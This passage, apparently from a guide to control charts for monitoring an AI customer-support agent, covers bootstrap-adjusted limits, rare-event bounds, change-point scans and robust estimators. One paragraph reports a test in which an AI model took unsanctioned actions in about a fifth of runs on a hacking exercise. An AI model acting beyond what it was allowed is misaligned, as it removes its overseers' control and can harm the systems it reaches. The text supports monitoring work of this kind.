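1. From the *n* reference values, estimate the mean and standard deviation. Calculate the alarm threshold *ĉ* that would give the target average run length if these estimates were exact.
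2. Draw *n* values at random from the reference sample, allowing repeats. Treat them as another company's reference sample, estimate its mean and standard deviation, and calculate the threshold *c*<sub>chosen</sub> that this company would pick.
3. The simulated company's future data come from the original reference sample, so its true process is known. Calculate the threshold *c*<sub>needed</sub> that would actually meet the target on those data when the chart uses the company's own mean and standard deviation. Record ln(*c*<sub>needed</sub>/*c*<sub>chosen</sub>).
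4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and take the 90th percentile of the recorded values, *d*.
5. Monitor with the threshold *ĉ* × e<sup>d</sup>.

In 90% of the simulated companies, multiplying the chosen threshold by e<sup>d</sup> would have been enough.

Gandy and Kvaløy tested this adjustment on a CUSUM with 50 normally distributed reference values and a target of 100 points between false alarms. Without it, only about half the charts met the target, and more than a fifth averaged less than 50 points between false alarms. With it, about 90% met the target. The adjustment only slightly delayed detection of a shift of one standard deviation, a much smaller delay than it causes on a Shewhart chart. Once both kinds of chart have guaranteed limits, the CUSUM detects almost every size of lasting shift sooner, according to Does and colleagues.

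The shape of the data affects which version of the method to use. Step 2 can draw from the reference values themselves or from a normal distribution fitted to them. When Gandy and Kvaløy tested the method on strongly skewed data, the normal version did not meet its guarantee. Drawing from the values themselves worked well, particularly with 500 of them. But for Shewhart charts they prefer a fitted distribution, because those charts depend on the extreme tail, and redrawing from 50 values can never produce one larger than the largest of them.

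An operator can avoid assuming any distribution by placing the upper limit at the largest reference value. For 90% confidence that no more than one ordinary value in 370 will exceed that limit, the operator needs 852 reference values. This is impractical for a chart of daily averages, which would need 852 days of data. But the support agent completes that many runs in two days, so the method could work for a limit on the number of tool calls in a single run.

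The method also extends to risk-adjusted charts. The company would redraw whole runs, keeping each task's features together with its outcome, and refit the risk model each time. When Gandy and Kvaløy tested this with a linear regression, the results were very similar to those for the simpler chart.

Knoth objects that a guarantee about an average run length is hard to explain to practitioners and makes the limits too wide. He prefers to set the chance of any false alarm within the number of points the operator plans to plot, such as 25% in 1,000 points. For EWMA charts of variance with samples of five, this widens the limits by about 8% with 30 reference samples, 5% with 50 and 1% with 400. With 50 reference samples, a chart designed to detect increases still takes 85 points instead of 38 to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation, but only 9.5 instead of 8 to detect a 50% rise.

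Knoth's criterion is easier to discuss with a manager. But his 25% is again an average over reference samples, and an unlucky operator's chance may be much higher. People may stop reading an agent's monitor after a few pointless searches, so the guarantee seems worth its drawbacks, at least until the company has a few hundred days of data.

### When the behaviour never appears in the sample

A month of reference runs may contain no case at all of the behaviour that worries the operator most. Suppose the support agent never sent one customer's payment details to another in 15,000 runs. If the true rate is *p* and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no case in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

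$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if no leak occurs in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 3/*n*. For 15,000 runs the bound is 0.02%, which at 500 runs a day still allows one leak every ten days. One observed leak would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two would raise it to about 6.3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 runs without a leak, which would take 600 days.

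The rule also holds only if the checker catches every case. If it catches 80%, as the support company's judge does for ordinary violations, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n*), or one leak every eight days.

A behaviour this harmful needs no control chart, because a single case is reason enough to stop and investigate. The reference sample still helps the company judge whether the first case means that the agent has changed. Suppose a leak occurs within ten days after a clean month. The company then has one case in 20,000 runs. If the rate never changed, there is a 25% chance that the case would fall in the last 5,000. The leak is therefore weak evidence of a change, and the fault may have been there all along.

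### Charting the runs between events

Some rare behaviour is tolerable at its usual rate but worth watching. Suppose that once in 2,500 runs, or about once every five days, the agent promises a delivery date that the order system does not support. A daily chart works poorly here. The average is 0.2 events a day, so three-sigma limits put the alarm at two events, and an agent whose behaviour has not changed will still trigger it about every 57 days. The chart also has no lower limit, so it cannot flag a drop in the rate.

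The better measure is the number of runs from one event to the next. If events are independent, the chance of a gap of *g* runs or fewer is

$$P(\text{gap} \le g) = 1 - (1-p)^g$$

Unlike the daily chart, gap charts can detect an improvement or a broken checker. With *p* = 1/2,500, only about one event in 740 should be followed by a gap of more than 16,500 runs, so 33 days without an event would be worth investigating.

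Single gaps between events are much worse at revealing an increase, because short gaps are common even when nothing has changed. Waiting for several events gives a clearer signal, as does using a Bernoulli CUSUM, which updates after every run. It uses the scores from the CUSUM in Steiner and colleagues' study of surgeons, but gives every run the same predicted risk. To detect a doubling, it adds 0.693 to the total for each event and subtracts 0.0004 for each run without one. The table compares three charts, each set to give about one false alarm a year.

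| Chart | Alarm | Average wait after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Single gaps | Two events within 34 runs | 93 days |
| Gaps across five events | Five events within about 5,400 runs | 29 days |
| Bernoulli CUSUM | Total above 3.06 | 30 days |

The figure for five events assumes that the change coincides with the start of a new group. If the change comes mid-group, the group's earlier events dilute the evidence. The CUSUM doesn't group events, so five in quick succession will trigger it whenever they occur.

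All three charts treat the rate of one in 2,500 as known. The relative standard error of an estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of events, so precision depends on the number of events rather than the number of runs. A month of 15,000 runs would contain about six events, which are compatible with any rate from one in 6,800 to one in 1,150. Reducing the standard error to 20% takes 25 events, or 125 days. Even then, if the true rate is 20% above the estimate, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 160 days instead of once a year. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes 100 events, or 500 days.

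The company can again handle this shortage by raising the threshold until most reference samples would meet the target. Gandy and Kvaløy note that Albers and Kallenberg worked out such limits for charts that count the runs until several events have occurred. The company can also chart a more common warning sign, such as every delivery date the agent states without first checking the order system, provided that the sign does rise with the behaviour of concern.

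### Why the number of days can matter more than the number of runs

Correlated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs. In the earlier example, the business customers' similar runs raised the variance to 1.9 times the binomial figure, so 15,000 runs provide only about as much information as 7,900 independent ones. Equally strong clustering would raise the rule-of-three bound on the leak rate to 0.038%, or one leak every five days.

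Differences between days can waste even more data, because more runs per day cannot make up for too few days unless the chart adjusts for the task mix. If day-to-day changes in the task mix alone give the flagged share a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points, as in the earlier example, an agent that completes 50,000 runs a day will have 350,000 runs after seven days, but the standard error of its average share will still be about 0.15 points. The support agent's 15,000 runs over 30 days give a slightly lower standard error, 0.14 points, with less than a twentieth of the runs.

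Correlation from one day to the next further reduces the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.5, sixty daily values estimate the average about as precisely as twenty independent ones. A bootstrap that draws single values at random destroys this correlation and makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The company should resample all of a customer's runs together when runs from the same customer are similar, and resample blocks of consecutive days when neighbouring days are similar. Does and colleagues found little research on guaranteed limits for data correlated over time, so an operator with such data should check the resulting limits by simulation.

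Calendar cycles also set a minimum length for the reference period. If customers bring different problems at weekends, a ten-day period that starts on a Saturday contains four weekend days, or 40%, when the true share is 29%. Using whole weeks avoids this bias. Monthly cycles are harder to handle because three months contain only three billing days. Three values can show roughly how high the measure goes on those days, but a standard deviation estimated from them has a standard error of about 50%. Until it has data from more billing days, the company could leave them off the chart and have somebody read a sample of runs from those days.

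Jiang and Yang conclude that no single minimum sample size exists, because the number needed depends on the chart, the estimator, the size of the shift that matters and the kind of guarantee. Published figures are therefore hard to apply to other settings. For example, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (Tran, 2026) finds that 100 or more reference samples keep the average time to a false alarm within about 1% of its target. That result is for a chart of the ratio of two measurements in short production runs. It is also an average over possible reference samples, so one operator's chart may be further from the target.

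How long an agent stays unchanged often limits how many reference runs a team can use. Few companies will leave the model, prompt and tools alone for 300 days, and a longer reference period makes a change partway through more likely. Pooling runs from before and after such a change can do more harm than using a small sample.

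## Testing whether the agent was stable during the reference period

Suppose the support company has 60 daily averages of tool calls. Before using them to set limits, it has to determine whether the agent behaved consistently on those days, and it has only the same 60 values to judge by.

The first step is to plot the reference data in time order. Jones-Farmer and colleagues also recommend the multivari chart, which shows several sources of variation at once. At a paper mill, one showed that most of the variation in the paper's strength came from differences between batches of raw material. The support company could plot individual runs grouped by customer within each day, to see whether customers or days differ more.

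### Trial limits

The company then calculates trial limits, which are control limits computed from the data under test. Suppose 58 of the 60 days average 6.0 tool calls with a standard deviation of 0.5, but day 12 has 9.0 and day 41 has 7.8. Three-sigma limits from all the days are about 4.1 and 8.1, so only day 12 lies outside them. The traces show that the order lookup kept failing that day and the agent kept retrying. Somebody has since repaired the lookup, so the company deletes day 12 and recalculates the limits.

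Day 41 falls outside the new limits of 4.4 and 7.7. Day 12 had widened the first limits enough to hide it, which is why the procedure has to repeat until every point outside the limits has been investigated. This time someone reads the traces and finds nothing odd. Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe deleting a point only when the analyst has found a reason for it and removed the cause from the process, so day 41 stays. Keeping it makes little difference here, since the limits without it would be 4.5 and 7.5. If the difference were large, the company could calculate the limits both ways to see how much depends on that day.

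Finding a cause does not always justify deleting the data. If day 12 had been a billing day, the baseline would have to allow for it, because another would follow within a month. If the repair changes how the agent normally works, the old data no longer describe the agent. Shiau and Sun (2009), in *A New Strategy for Phase I Analysis in SPC*, would then have the analyst collect new data and start again.

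### What automatic deletion does to the limits

Jones-Farmer and colleagues call it unwise to let a program automatically delete every point outside the limits and recalculate the limits until no such points remain, because the model behind the limits may be wrong. In that case, the points outside may be ordinary variation.

The damage from repeated deletion depends on the distribution of the data. Suppose a daily measure follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. With plenty of data and no deletions, three-sigma limits give a false alarm about once every 72 days. Repeated deletion removes 3.6% of the days, all of them ordinary, and narrows the limits by 30%, so false alarms come about once every 28 days. With normal data, the same procedure narrows the limits by less than 2%.

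Automatic deletion also goes wrong when many of the points really are bad. Shiau and Sun simulated reference periods of 30 samples with five values each, shifted the mean in some of the samples, and repeatedly deleted points outside three-sigma limits until none fell outside.

| Shifted samples | Size of shift (standard deviations) | Good samples deleted | Shifted samples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
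| 0 | – | 0.08 of 30 | – |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.7 of 24 | 5.4 of 6 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 3.6 of 18 | 7.0 of 12 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 12.9 of 18 | 11.9 of 12 |

In the last row, the 12 shifted samples move the centre line 1.6 standard deviations towards them. An average of five values has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, so the good samples are about 3.6 standard errors from the centre line, and 72% of them fall outside the first trial limits.

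Shiau and Sun's remedy is to delete only the most extreme point, recalculate, and repeat. This procedure caught about as many shifted samples and deleted hardly any good ones. They also suggest looking for causes only after it has finished, which avoids investigating points that seemed extreme only because of a worse one. The support company could use the procedure to list days to investigate, then put back every day for which it finds no cause. It could also use estimates that resist bad values without deleting any, which are covered in the section on estimating the baseline when some reference runs are bad.

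### False alarms over a whole period

The 15% chance of a false alarm in sixty stable days, mentioned earlier, comes from a simple formula. If each of *m* points from a stable process has the same probability *p* of falling outside, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

For normal data and three-sigma limits with known parameters, Jones-Farmer and colleagues put the probability that a stable process has at least one point outside the limits at 7.8% for 30 points and 12.6% for 50. Shiau and Sun also found 7.8% when they simulated 30 samples of five and estimated the limits from the same data, so estimating the limits makes little difference, at least with samples of this kind. For 60 days of the support agent's flagged runs, which have a slightly heavy upper tail, the probability is about 17%. *Phase I Control Charts for Independent Bernoulli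 Data* (2001) confirms that, for charts of proportions in general, the probability rises with the number of samples.

A company can limit false alarms by first choosing an acceptable probability of at least one over the whole reference period, then widening the limits to match. For 60 normally distributed values with a known mean and spread, limits at about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean reduce that probability to 5%. A company that tests several measures needs wider limits still, because five independent charts at 5% each have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

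These calculations depend heavily on the data being normally distributed. Jones-Farmer and colleagues give the example of a range chart, which plots the gap between the largest and smallest value in each sample. A chart of 30 samples of five was designed for a false-alarm probability of 0.10, but the actual probability was 0.215 with normal data and 0.918 with heavy-tailed data. An operator with heavy-tailed data would therefore nearly always conclude that a stable process was unstable. Charting standard deviations instead is better, but *A Distribution-Free Phase I Control Chart for Subgroup Scale* reports that those charts also give too many false alarms in Phase I, even with normal data.

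Charts of sample means are affected less, but still badly. In one study that Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe, a mean chart designed for a false-alarm probability of 0.10 had an actual probability close to 0.50 with some combinations of heavy-tailed samples.

This is a practical problem for agents because tool calls, cost and running time per run usually have a long upper tail. Testing for normality first does not help much, since a few bad days can make normal data look non-normal. Zwetsloot and colleagues also advise against transforming the data to look normal before plotting them, because nonlinear transformations can hide informative outliers.

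### Charts based on ranks

Distribution-free charts keep the designed false-alarm probability whatever the shape of the data. The mean-rank chart is one of the simplest. The analyst takes *m* samples of *n* values each, ranks all *N* = *mn* values together from lowest to highest, and averages the ranks within each sample. If nothing changed, each sample should have an average rank near the middle. The plotted value for sample *i*, with average rank R̄<sub>i</sub>, is

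$$Z_i = \frac{\bar R_i - \frac{N+1}{2}}{\sqrt{\frac{(N-n)(N+1)}{12n}}}$$

Suppose the support company draws 15 runs at random from each of 50 days and ranks all 750 by number of tool calls, breaking ties at random. If the agent was stable, a day's mean rank has an expected value of 375.5 and a standard deviation of 55.4. *A Comparison of Phase I Control Charts* (Coelho, Chakraborti and Graham, 2015) gives limits of ±3.196 standard deviations for this design and a false-alarm probability of 5%. A day stands out if its mean rank is below about 199 or above about 552. A single run with 400 tool calls can't distort the result, because its rank can't exceed 750.

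In Coelho and colleagues' simulations of this design, the mean-rank chart's false-alarm probability stayed close to 5% with normal, skewed and heavy-tailed data. An ordinary mean chart's exceeded 25% with heavy tails. To compare detection fairly, they widened the mean chart's limits until its false-alarm probability was also 5%, then shifted one of the 50 samples by one standard deviation of the individual values. With heavy-tailed data, the mean-rank chart detected the shift 93% of the time and the mean chart 32%. With normal data, the mean chart did only slightly better, at 72% against 66%.

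The chart has two limitations for an agent. First, it compares differences between days with differences between runs on the same day, so if it used all 500 daily runs, it would detect even small, ordinary changes in the task mix and signal instability nearly every time. Second, it is unsuitable for a measure with a single value per day. Jones-Farmer and colleagues report that the developers of the rank-based charts did not recommend them for samples smaller than five.

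### Finding a lasting change

A lasting change can escape trial limits altogether, because the change itself widens them. Suppose the support agent averages 6.0 tool calls for 37 days and 7.0 for the next 23, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each stretch. The overall mean is 6.38. The variance is the ordinary variance plus a component from the difference between the stretches:

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + \tfrac{37}{60}\times\tfrac{23}{60}\times(7.0-6.0)^2} \approx 0.70$$

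The pooled three-sigma limits are about 4.3 and 8.5. The first stretch alone would give limits of 4.5 and 7.5, and the second would give 5.5 and 8.5. The chance that at least one of the 60 days falls outside the pooled limits is only about 5%, so the data would usually pass the trial-limit procedure as stable.

The company would then be using a lower limit that is far too low for an agent that now averages 7.0. If the average fell back to 6.0, perhaps because the agent had stopped checking orders before issuing refunds, the chart would take almost nine years on average to give an alarm. With limits of 5.5 and 8.5, it would take about six days.

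Laney's p′ chart estimates the spread from differences between neighbouring days, which gives narrower limits of about 4.9 and 7.9. On average, about one of the 60 days falls outside these limits, typically an unusually low day from the first stretch or an unusually high one from the second. Deleting that day would still leave the two stretches mixed together.

A better method is to look for the change directly. Jones-Farmer and colleagues mention a simple plot for this, the running total of each day's deviation from the overall mean. In the example, the total falls by about 0.38 a day to −14.2 on day 37, then climbs back to zero. The lowest point marks the last day at the old level.

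A likelihood-ratio scan does the same thing with a formal test. For every possible split, it compares how well two averages fit the data with how well one does. For normal data with standard deviation σ, twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a split after day *t* is

$$\Lambda_t = \frac{t\,(n-t)}{n}\cdot\frac{(\bar x_{\text{before}} - \bar x_{\text{after}})^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The differences between neighbouring days give an estimate of σ, because a single step affects only one of them. The table shows the result for selected splits, assuming for simplicity that each stretch averages exactly 6.0 or 7.0 wherever the scan divides it.

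| Split after day | Average before | Average after | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.46 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 6.58 | 17.6 |
| 30 | 6.00 | 6.77 | 35.3 |
| 36 | 6.00 | 6.96 | 52.9 |
| **37** | **6.00** | **7.00** | **56.7** |
| 38 | 6.03 | 7.00 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 6.26 | 7.00 | 18.3 |

The peak comes after day 37, so day 38 is the estimated first day at the new level. The peak value of 56.7 is far above the threshold of about 11 that keeps the chance of a false detection anywhere among the 59 splits below 5%, so something almost certainly changed. The exact date is less certain. With real day-to-day noise, the scan picks exactly the right day about 64% of the time when the shift is two standard deviations, and only 28% of the time when it is one. The search for a cause should therefore cover several days on either side of day 38.

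After finding one change, the analyst scans the stretches before and after it for others. If the new level will continue, the analyst should calculate the centre line from the last 23 days alone. But if the spread looks the same in both stretches, the analyst can use all 60 days to estimate it, which reduces the standard error of the estimated standard deviation from about 15% to 9%.

The agent may have been unstable even if the scan finds nothing. With 60 days and this threshold, a step at the midpoint must be about 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.43 tool calls, to have a 50% chance of detection. A step five days before the end must be about 1.6 standard deviations for the same chance. The scan is therefore least sensitive to the most recent changes, which are the most likely to matter once monitoring begins.

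### A scan without the normal distribution

Capizzi and Masarotto (2013), in *Distribution-Free Phase I Analysis of Univariate Data*, replace the normal assumption with shuffling. If the agent was stable, and the days are independent, the 60 values could equally well have come in any order. Real steps in the data should therefore stand out against steps found in shuffled copies. Their method works roughly like this:

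1. Find the split that best separates the series into two levels, then keep adding splits up to a set maximum. After each, record how much of the variation the steps explain.
2. Shuffle the values at random, repeat the search, and record the same figures. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Compare the real figures with those from the shuffled copies. This gives a p-value, the probability of steps this clear in a stable series.
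4. Test for changes in the spread as well as the level, and adjust the two p-values because there are two tests.

For 60 daily values, the default settings of their software allow up to four steps, with at least six days in each stretch.

The search explains more variation with each step it adds, so the figures for one step and for four are not directly comparable. *Phase I Distribution-Free Analysis of Multivariate Data* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2017), which extends the approach to several measures at once, shows how to combine them. From the figure for each number of steps, the method subtracts the average for that number of steps across shuffled copies of the data, then divides by the standard deviation across those copies. The largest result is the test statistic, and the p-value is the share of shuffled copies whose own largest result is at least as big.

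Because the method assumes no distribution, it cannot be used to judge a single odd day. According to the 2017 paper, one extreme value could come from a brief fault or from a process whose ordinary values have very long tails, and the data cannot be used to distinguish the two. The support company can distinguish them by reading the traces from that day.

Shuffling also destroys harmless patterns in time. If busy weekends always bring more tool calls, or days with many calls tend to follow one another, the real series will look more orderly than its shuffled copies and the method will report changes that never happened. The company should first subtract the usual level for each day of the week, then use the residuals from a time-series model if neighbouring days are still correlated.

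### Matching a change to an event

Once the scan finds a date, the company can compare it with the events in the agent's log. A matching date alone doesn't establish the cause, but each likely cause should leave other signs that the company can check for.

| Event | What else should be true if it caused the change |
|---|---|
| Model update, announced or not | Answers to the probe set change on the same date |
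| Prompt edit | The change is largest on tasks that the edited passage covers |
| New or altered tool | The extra calls go to that tool, or to others that make up for its failures |
| Memory reset | The agent repeats lookups it had stopped making, and the effect fades as the memory fills up again |
| New customers or products | Runs for existing customers and products stay the same |
| Change in logging or in the judge | Reprocessing old traces gives different figures |

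The company needs these signs because agents change so often that an event can fall close to a detected change by chance. Suppose the log contains ten unrelated events at random times in 60 days, and the company accepts any event within two days of the detected change. The chance of at least one match is about 58%. If the signs don't show whether an event caused the change, the company can deliberately compare the old and new versions, as described under updating the baseline.

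Which data to keep depends on what caused the change on day 38. If the cause was a new model that will stay in use, the first 37 days describe the agent running on its old model. If it was a large new customer, the agent may not have changed, and charting by task type could make all 60 days usable. If it was a faulty tool that somebody has since repaired, the first 37 days may be the better guide.

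### An agent that never settles

Zwetsloot and colleagues observe that processes are typically unstable in Phase I, in unpredictable ways, and that an initial study often leads to collecting a new data set. An agent under active development may be unstable in the new data set too.

Suppose the company edits the prompt every Monday, and each edit moves the average number of tool calls. The company then never has more than seven days of data between edits, and a standard deviation estimated from seven values has a standard error of about 29%. It could instead treat the edits as part of ordinary variation. If the weekly levels vary around 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the total standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.78, which puts the limits at about 3.7 and 8.3. In a week with a level of 6.0, a rise of one tool call would have less than a 0.4% chance per day of triggering an alarm,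 compared with 16% under limits of 4.5 and 7.5. The wider limits can catch a runaway loop but little else, and they make sense only if future edits will resemble past ones.

Gradual change is harder to recognise. If an agent's memory grows and its average rises by 0.02 tool calls a day, the total rise over 60 days is 1.2. The scan tests only for steps, so it would probably report one near day 30, with Λ at about 22. Scanning each half again would usually find nothing more. The company would then look for a single event that caused the change, and if its log is busy, it might well blame an unrelated one. Plotting the data on each side of the split helps prevent this mistake, because the slope would still be visible.

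No single baseline exists yet if the latest stable stretch is too short to give usable limits, if the measure is still rising or falling at the end of the period, or if changes keep appearing and nobody can find their causes. More data of the same kind will not help, and limits calculated from the pooled data would hide the instability. Using a chart that starts without a reference period will not solve the problem either, since Jones-Farmer and colleagues report that such charts perform poorly when the process is unstable at the start.

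The company can then hold the prompt, tools and memory settings fixed for a few weeks and test again, or find and remove the causes one at a time. Meanwhile it has to rely on fixed rules, such as the cap on refunds, and on people reading a sample of runs. It may not need to wait for every measure. If the number of tool calls changes with each prompt edit but the share of confirmed violations has stayed level, the company can start charting violations now.

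## Estimating the baseline when some reference runs are bad

Checking the reference period for instability will not find every bad run. Some odd days never get an explanation, and misbehaviour that occurs at the same rate every day doesn't show up in a plot over time. Statisticians use the term "contamination" for bad data in a reference sample. The best defence depends on how the bad runs are spread over the period.

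| Pattern | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered bad runs | The agent gets stuck in 1% of runs, every day | An estimate that resists bad runs within each day |
| Bad cluster | The order lookup fails for one day | An estimate that resists bad days |
| Lasting bad stretch | A faulty prompt stays in use for three weeks | Dating the change and separating the stretches |

Suppose a normal run makes 6 tool calls and a stuck run makes 66. If 1% of runs get stuck each day, every day's average rises by 0.6. The median of those daily averages rises by 0.6 too, so the company has to look at individual runs instead. It should still plot the daily average in live monitoring, because the median across each day's runs would hardly move if stuck runs rose from 1% to 5%.

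A median also does little to correct for a lasting change in behaviour. In the earlier example of an agent that averaged 6.0 tool calls for 37 days and 7.0 for the next 23, the median of all 60 days would be about 6.34, barely better than the mean of 6.38. The counts from the two periods overlap too much for either set to look like outliers, so the company needs the scan for a lasting change.

### How bad values hide one another

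Suppose the company has ten daily averages of tool calls: 5.8, 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 6.2, 6.0, 5.9, 6.1, 9.5 and 9.8. The last two are clearly unusual, but they raise the mean to 6.73 and the standard deviation to 1.54. This puts the upper three-sigma limit near 11.4, so neither day is flagged. This effect is known as masking. Deleting outliers and recalculating the limits doesn't help, because no point falls outside the original limits.

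If *k* of *n* values are bad and all equally far from the rest, none of them can lie more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{nk}}$$

standard deviations from the mean, however extreme they are. With one bad value in ten, the maximum is 2.85. A single bad day in a ten-day sample can therefore never cross three-sigma limits calculated this way, even if the agent made a million tool calls. In a 60-day sample, six equally bad days can be at most 2.97 standard deviations from the mean, so they always stay hidden.

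Estimating the spread from differences between neighbouring days works better in this example. The upper limit is then about 8.2, because the two bad days are adjacent and add only one large difference. If they fell on days 4 and 8, they would add four large differences, and the limit would be above 11 again.

### Robust estimators

A robust estimator is one that a minority of bad values cannot move far. The best-known pair is the median, for the centre, and the scaled median absolute deviation (MAD), for the spread:

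$$\text{MAD} = 1.4826 \times \text{median of } |x_i - \text{median}(x)|$$

Half of all normally distributed values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so dividing the middle distance by 0.6745, or multiplying it by 1.4826, gives an estimate of the standard deviation. In the example, the median is 6.05 and the middle distance from it is 0.15, so the MAD is 0.22. The limits are then about 5.4 and 6.7, and both bad days fall outside them. In small samples the MAD is too low on average, as *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) confirms by simulation. With ten values it is 8% or 9% too low on average, and correcting for this moves the upper limit to 6.8.

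Other robust estimators use the data differently. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator averages every pair of values and takes the median of those averages. Q<sub>n</sub>, an estimator of spread, sorts the distances between all pairs of values, takes the one about a quarter of the way up, and multiplies it by 2.22.

Statisticians compare such estimators by breakdown point and efficiency. The breakdown point is the largest share of values that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the estimate arbitrarily wrong. Efficiency measures precision on clean, normally distributed data. An estimator with 50% efficiency needs twice as much data as the best estimator to be equally precise.

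| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% | 6.73 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% at each end | 20% | 87% | 6.05 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 29% | 95% | 6.05 |
| Median | 50% | 64% | 6.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0% | 100% | 1.54 |
| Scaled MAD | 50% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Q<sub>n</sub> | 50% | 83% | 0.22 |

The breakdown points in the table are for large samples. Park and colleagues show that with ten values, the median can withstand four bad ones, and their formula for the usual version of Hodges–Lehmann gives two. A trimmed mean also requires guessing how much of the data is contaminated. In the example, trimming 10% at each end would remove the 9.8 but leave the 9.5, giving a mean of 6.46.

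The MAD's low efficiency matters because control limits are very sensitive to errors in the spread. With 50 clean days, the standard error of the estimated spread is about 10% for the standard deviation but 17% for the MAD. Q<sub>n</sub> tolerates as many bad values as the MAD and has a standard error of 11%, so it is usually the better choice when software can do the calculation.

These estimators also flag values in a naturally long tail as contamination. If a measure follows an exponential distribution, where many values are small and a few are large, limits from the median and MAD exclude 5.9% of ordinary values, compared with 1.8% for standard three-sigma limits. Tool calls per run often have a tail like this, so a run outside robust limits is worth inspecting rather than deleting automatically.

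### How much the choice matters in simulations

Alakent and Mutlu (2016), in *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts*, simulated charts of the spread within each sample. For the support agent, such a chart would show how much runs on the same day differ in number of tool calls. Alakent and Mutlu set every chart to average 370 samples between false alarms when the reference data were clean, then contaminated a fifth of the data in three ways.

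In the version most relevant to agents, the bad values were scattered through all the samples and skewed upwards, as values from stuck runs would be. With the heaviest contamination, the usual estimate of the spread led to a false alarm every 38.5 samples on average, while Q<sub>n</sub> led to one every 364, almost the same as with clean data.

An inflated estimate of the spread causes more false alarms because, on this kind of chart, it raises the lower limit as well as the upper one. Many ordinary samples then fall below the lower limit and look suspiciously uniform, while a real increase in spread still fits under the upper limit. When the scattered bad values were symmetric instead of skewed, a chart based on the usual estimate gave a false alarm every 78 samples, yet took 481 samples on average to detect a 40% rise in the standard deviation. The best robust combination still took 288,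 so robust estimation undid only part of the damage.

The third version made a fifth of the samples entirely bad and left the others clean. The ordinary standard deviation worked best within each sample, because no sample mixed good and bad data. A robust estimator was needed instead when combining the samples' standard deviations into one estimate. Replacing their mean with a smoothed form of the median cut the average time to detect the 40% rise from 471 samples to 66. An operator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can use a robust estimator at both steps, though this makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

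Combining days is harder when they have different numbers of runs. Park, Ouyang and Wang (2022), in *Development of robust X-bar charts with unequal sample sizes*, calculate a robust estimate for each sample and then take a weighted average, giving more precise samples more weight. Weighting by the number of observations is best for means but not always for medians, though the difference is negligible with hundreds of runs a day. Their method suits cases where bad runs are scattered across days, but one wholly bad day can still distort the result because the last step is an average.

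A contamination rate of 20% is plausible for an AI agent, at least in demanding tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) when the UK AI Security Institute tested it on a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off. Rates in ordinary customer service should be much lower. The share of bad runs also need not equal the share of outliers on any particular measure.

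### Screening first, then an ordinary estimate

Bad values still shift robust estimates somewhat. If a fifth of the days in a large sample have values that are far too high, the median lies about 0.32 standard deviations above the true centre and the MAD is 38% too large. The upper limit is then about 4.5 true standard deviations above the true centre instead of 3. This limit is low enough to catch the very bad days, but a lasting rise of one standard deviation would take about ten years to trigger an alarm on a daily chart.

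It therefore makes sense to use robust limits only to find the bad days, and then to set the final limits by ordinary estimation from the remaining days. *A Robust Standard Deviation Control Chart* (Schoonhoven and Does, 2012) presents such a method. It measures the spread of each sample by its interquartile range, the width of its middle half, and takes a trimmed mean of these ranges. A first chart based on that mean identifies suspect data, which are removed before the standard deviations of the remaining samples are averaged. The method was nearly as precise as the usual one on clean data and much better on contaminated data.

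In the ten-day example, screening removes the 9.5 and the 9.8. The other eight days have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which gives limits of 5.6 and 6.4. But eight days are far too few for live monitoring. With the 90% guarantee described earlier, the multiplier would rise from 3 to about 5, and the limits would widen to about 5.3 and 6.7.

Screening still deletes days automatically, so the company should read the traces from each deleted day and restore the day if it turns out to be ordinary.

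### Several measures at once

Some bad days are visible only when the operator looks at two measures together. Suppose the company charts tool calls and order lookups per run, which have a correlation of 0.9. On one day, tool calls are 1.5 standard deviations above average and lookups are 1.5 below. Each is well within its own limits, but the combination is very unusual and could mean that the agent is acting on orders without checking them.

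The standard measure of such oddity is the squared distance from the centre, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the measures:

$$T^2 = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\mathsf T}\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here **x** holds the day's values, **μ** their averages and **Σ** the covariance matrix, a table of the variances and covariances. For this day *T*² is 45, which exceeds the limit of 11.8 that is equivalent to three sigma.

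Masking is just as serious here. If a tenth of the reference days are like this one, they weaken the estimated correlation so much that their *T*² falls to about 7, and none crosses the limit. A separate median and MAD for each measure would not reveal them either, because those ignore the correlation.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) deals with this by basing the estimates on the most tightly packed group of days. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the volume that the data occupy, so the method looks for the group with the smallest one. For two measures and 60 days, the most resistant version uses 31 days. There are about 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose those, so software searches like this:

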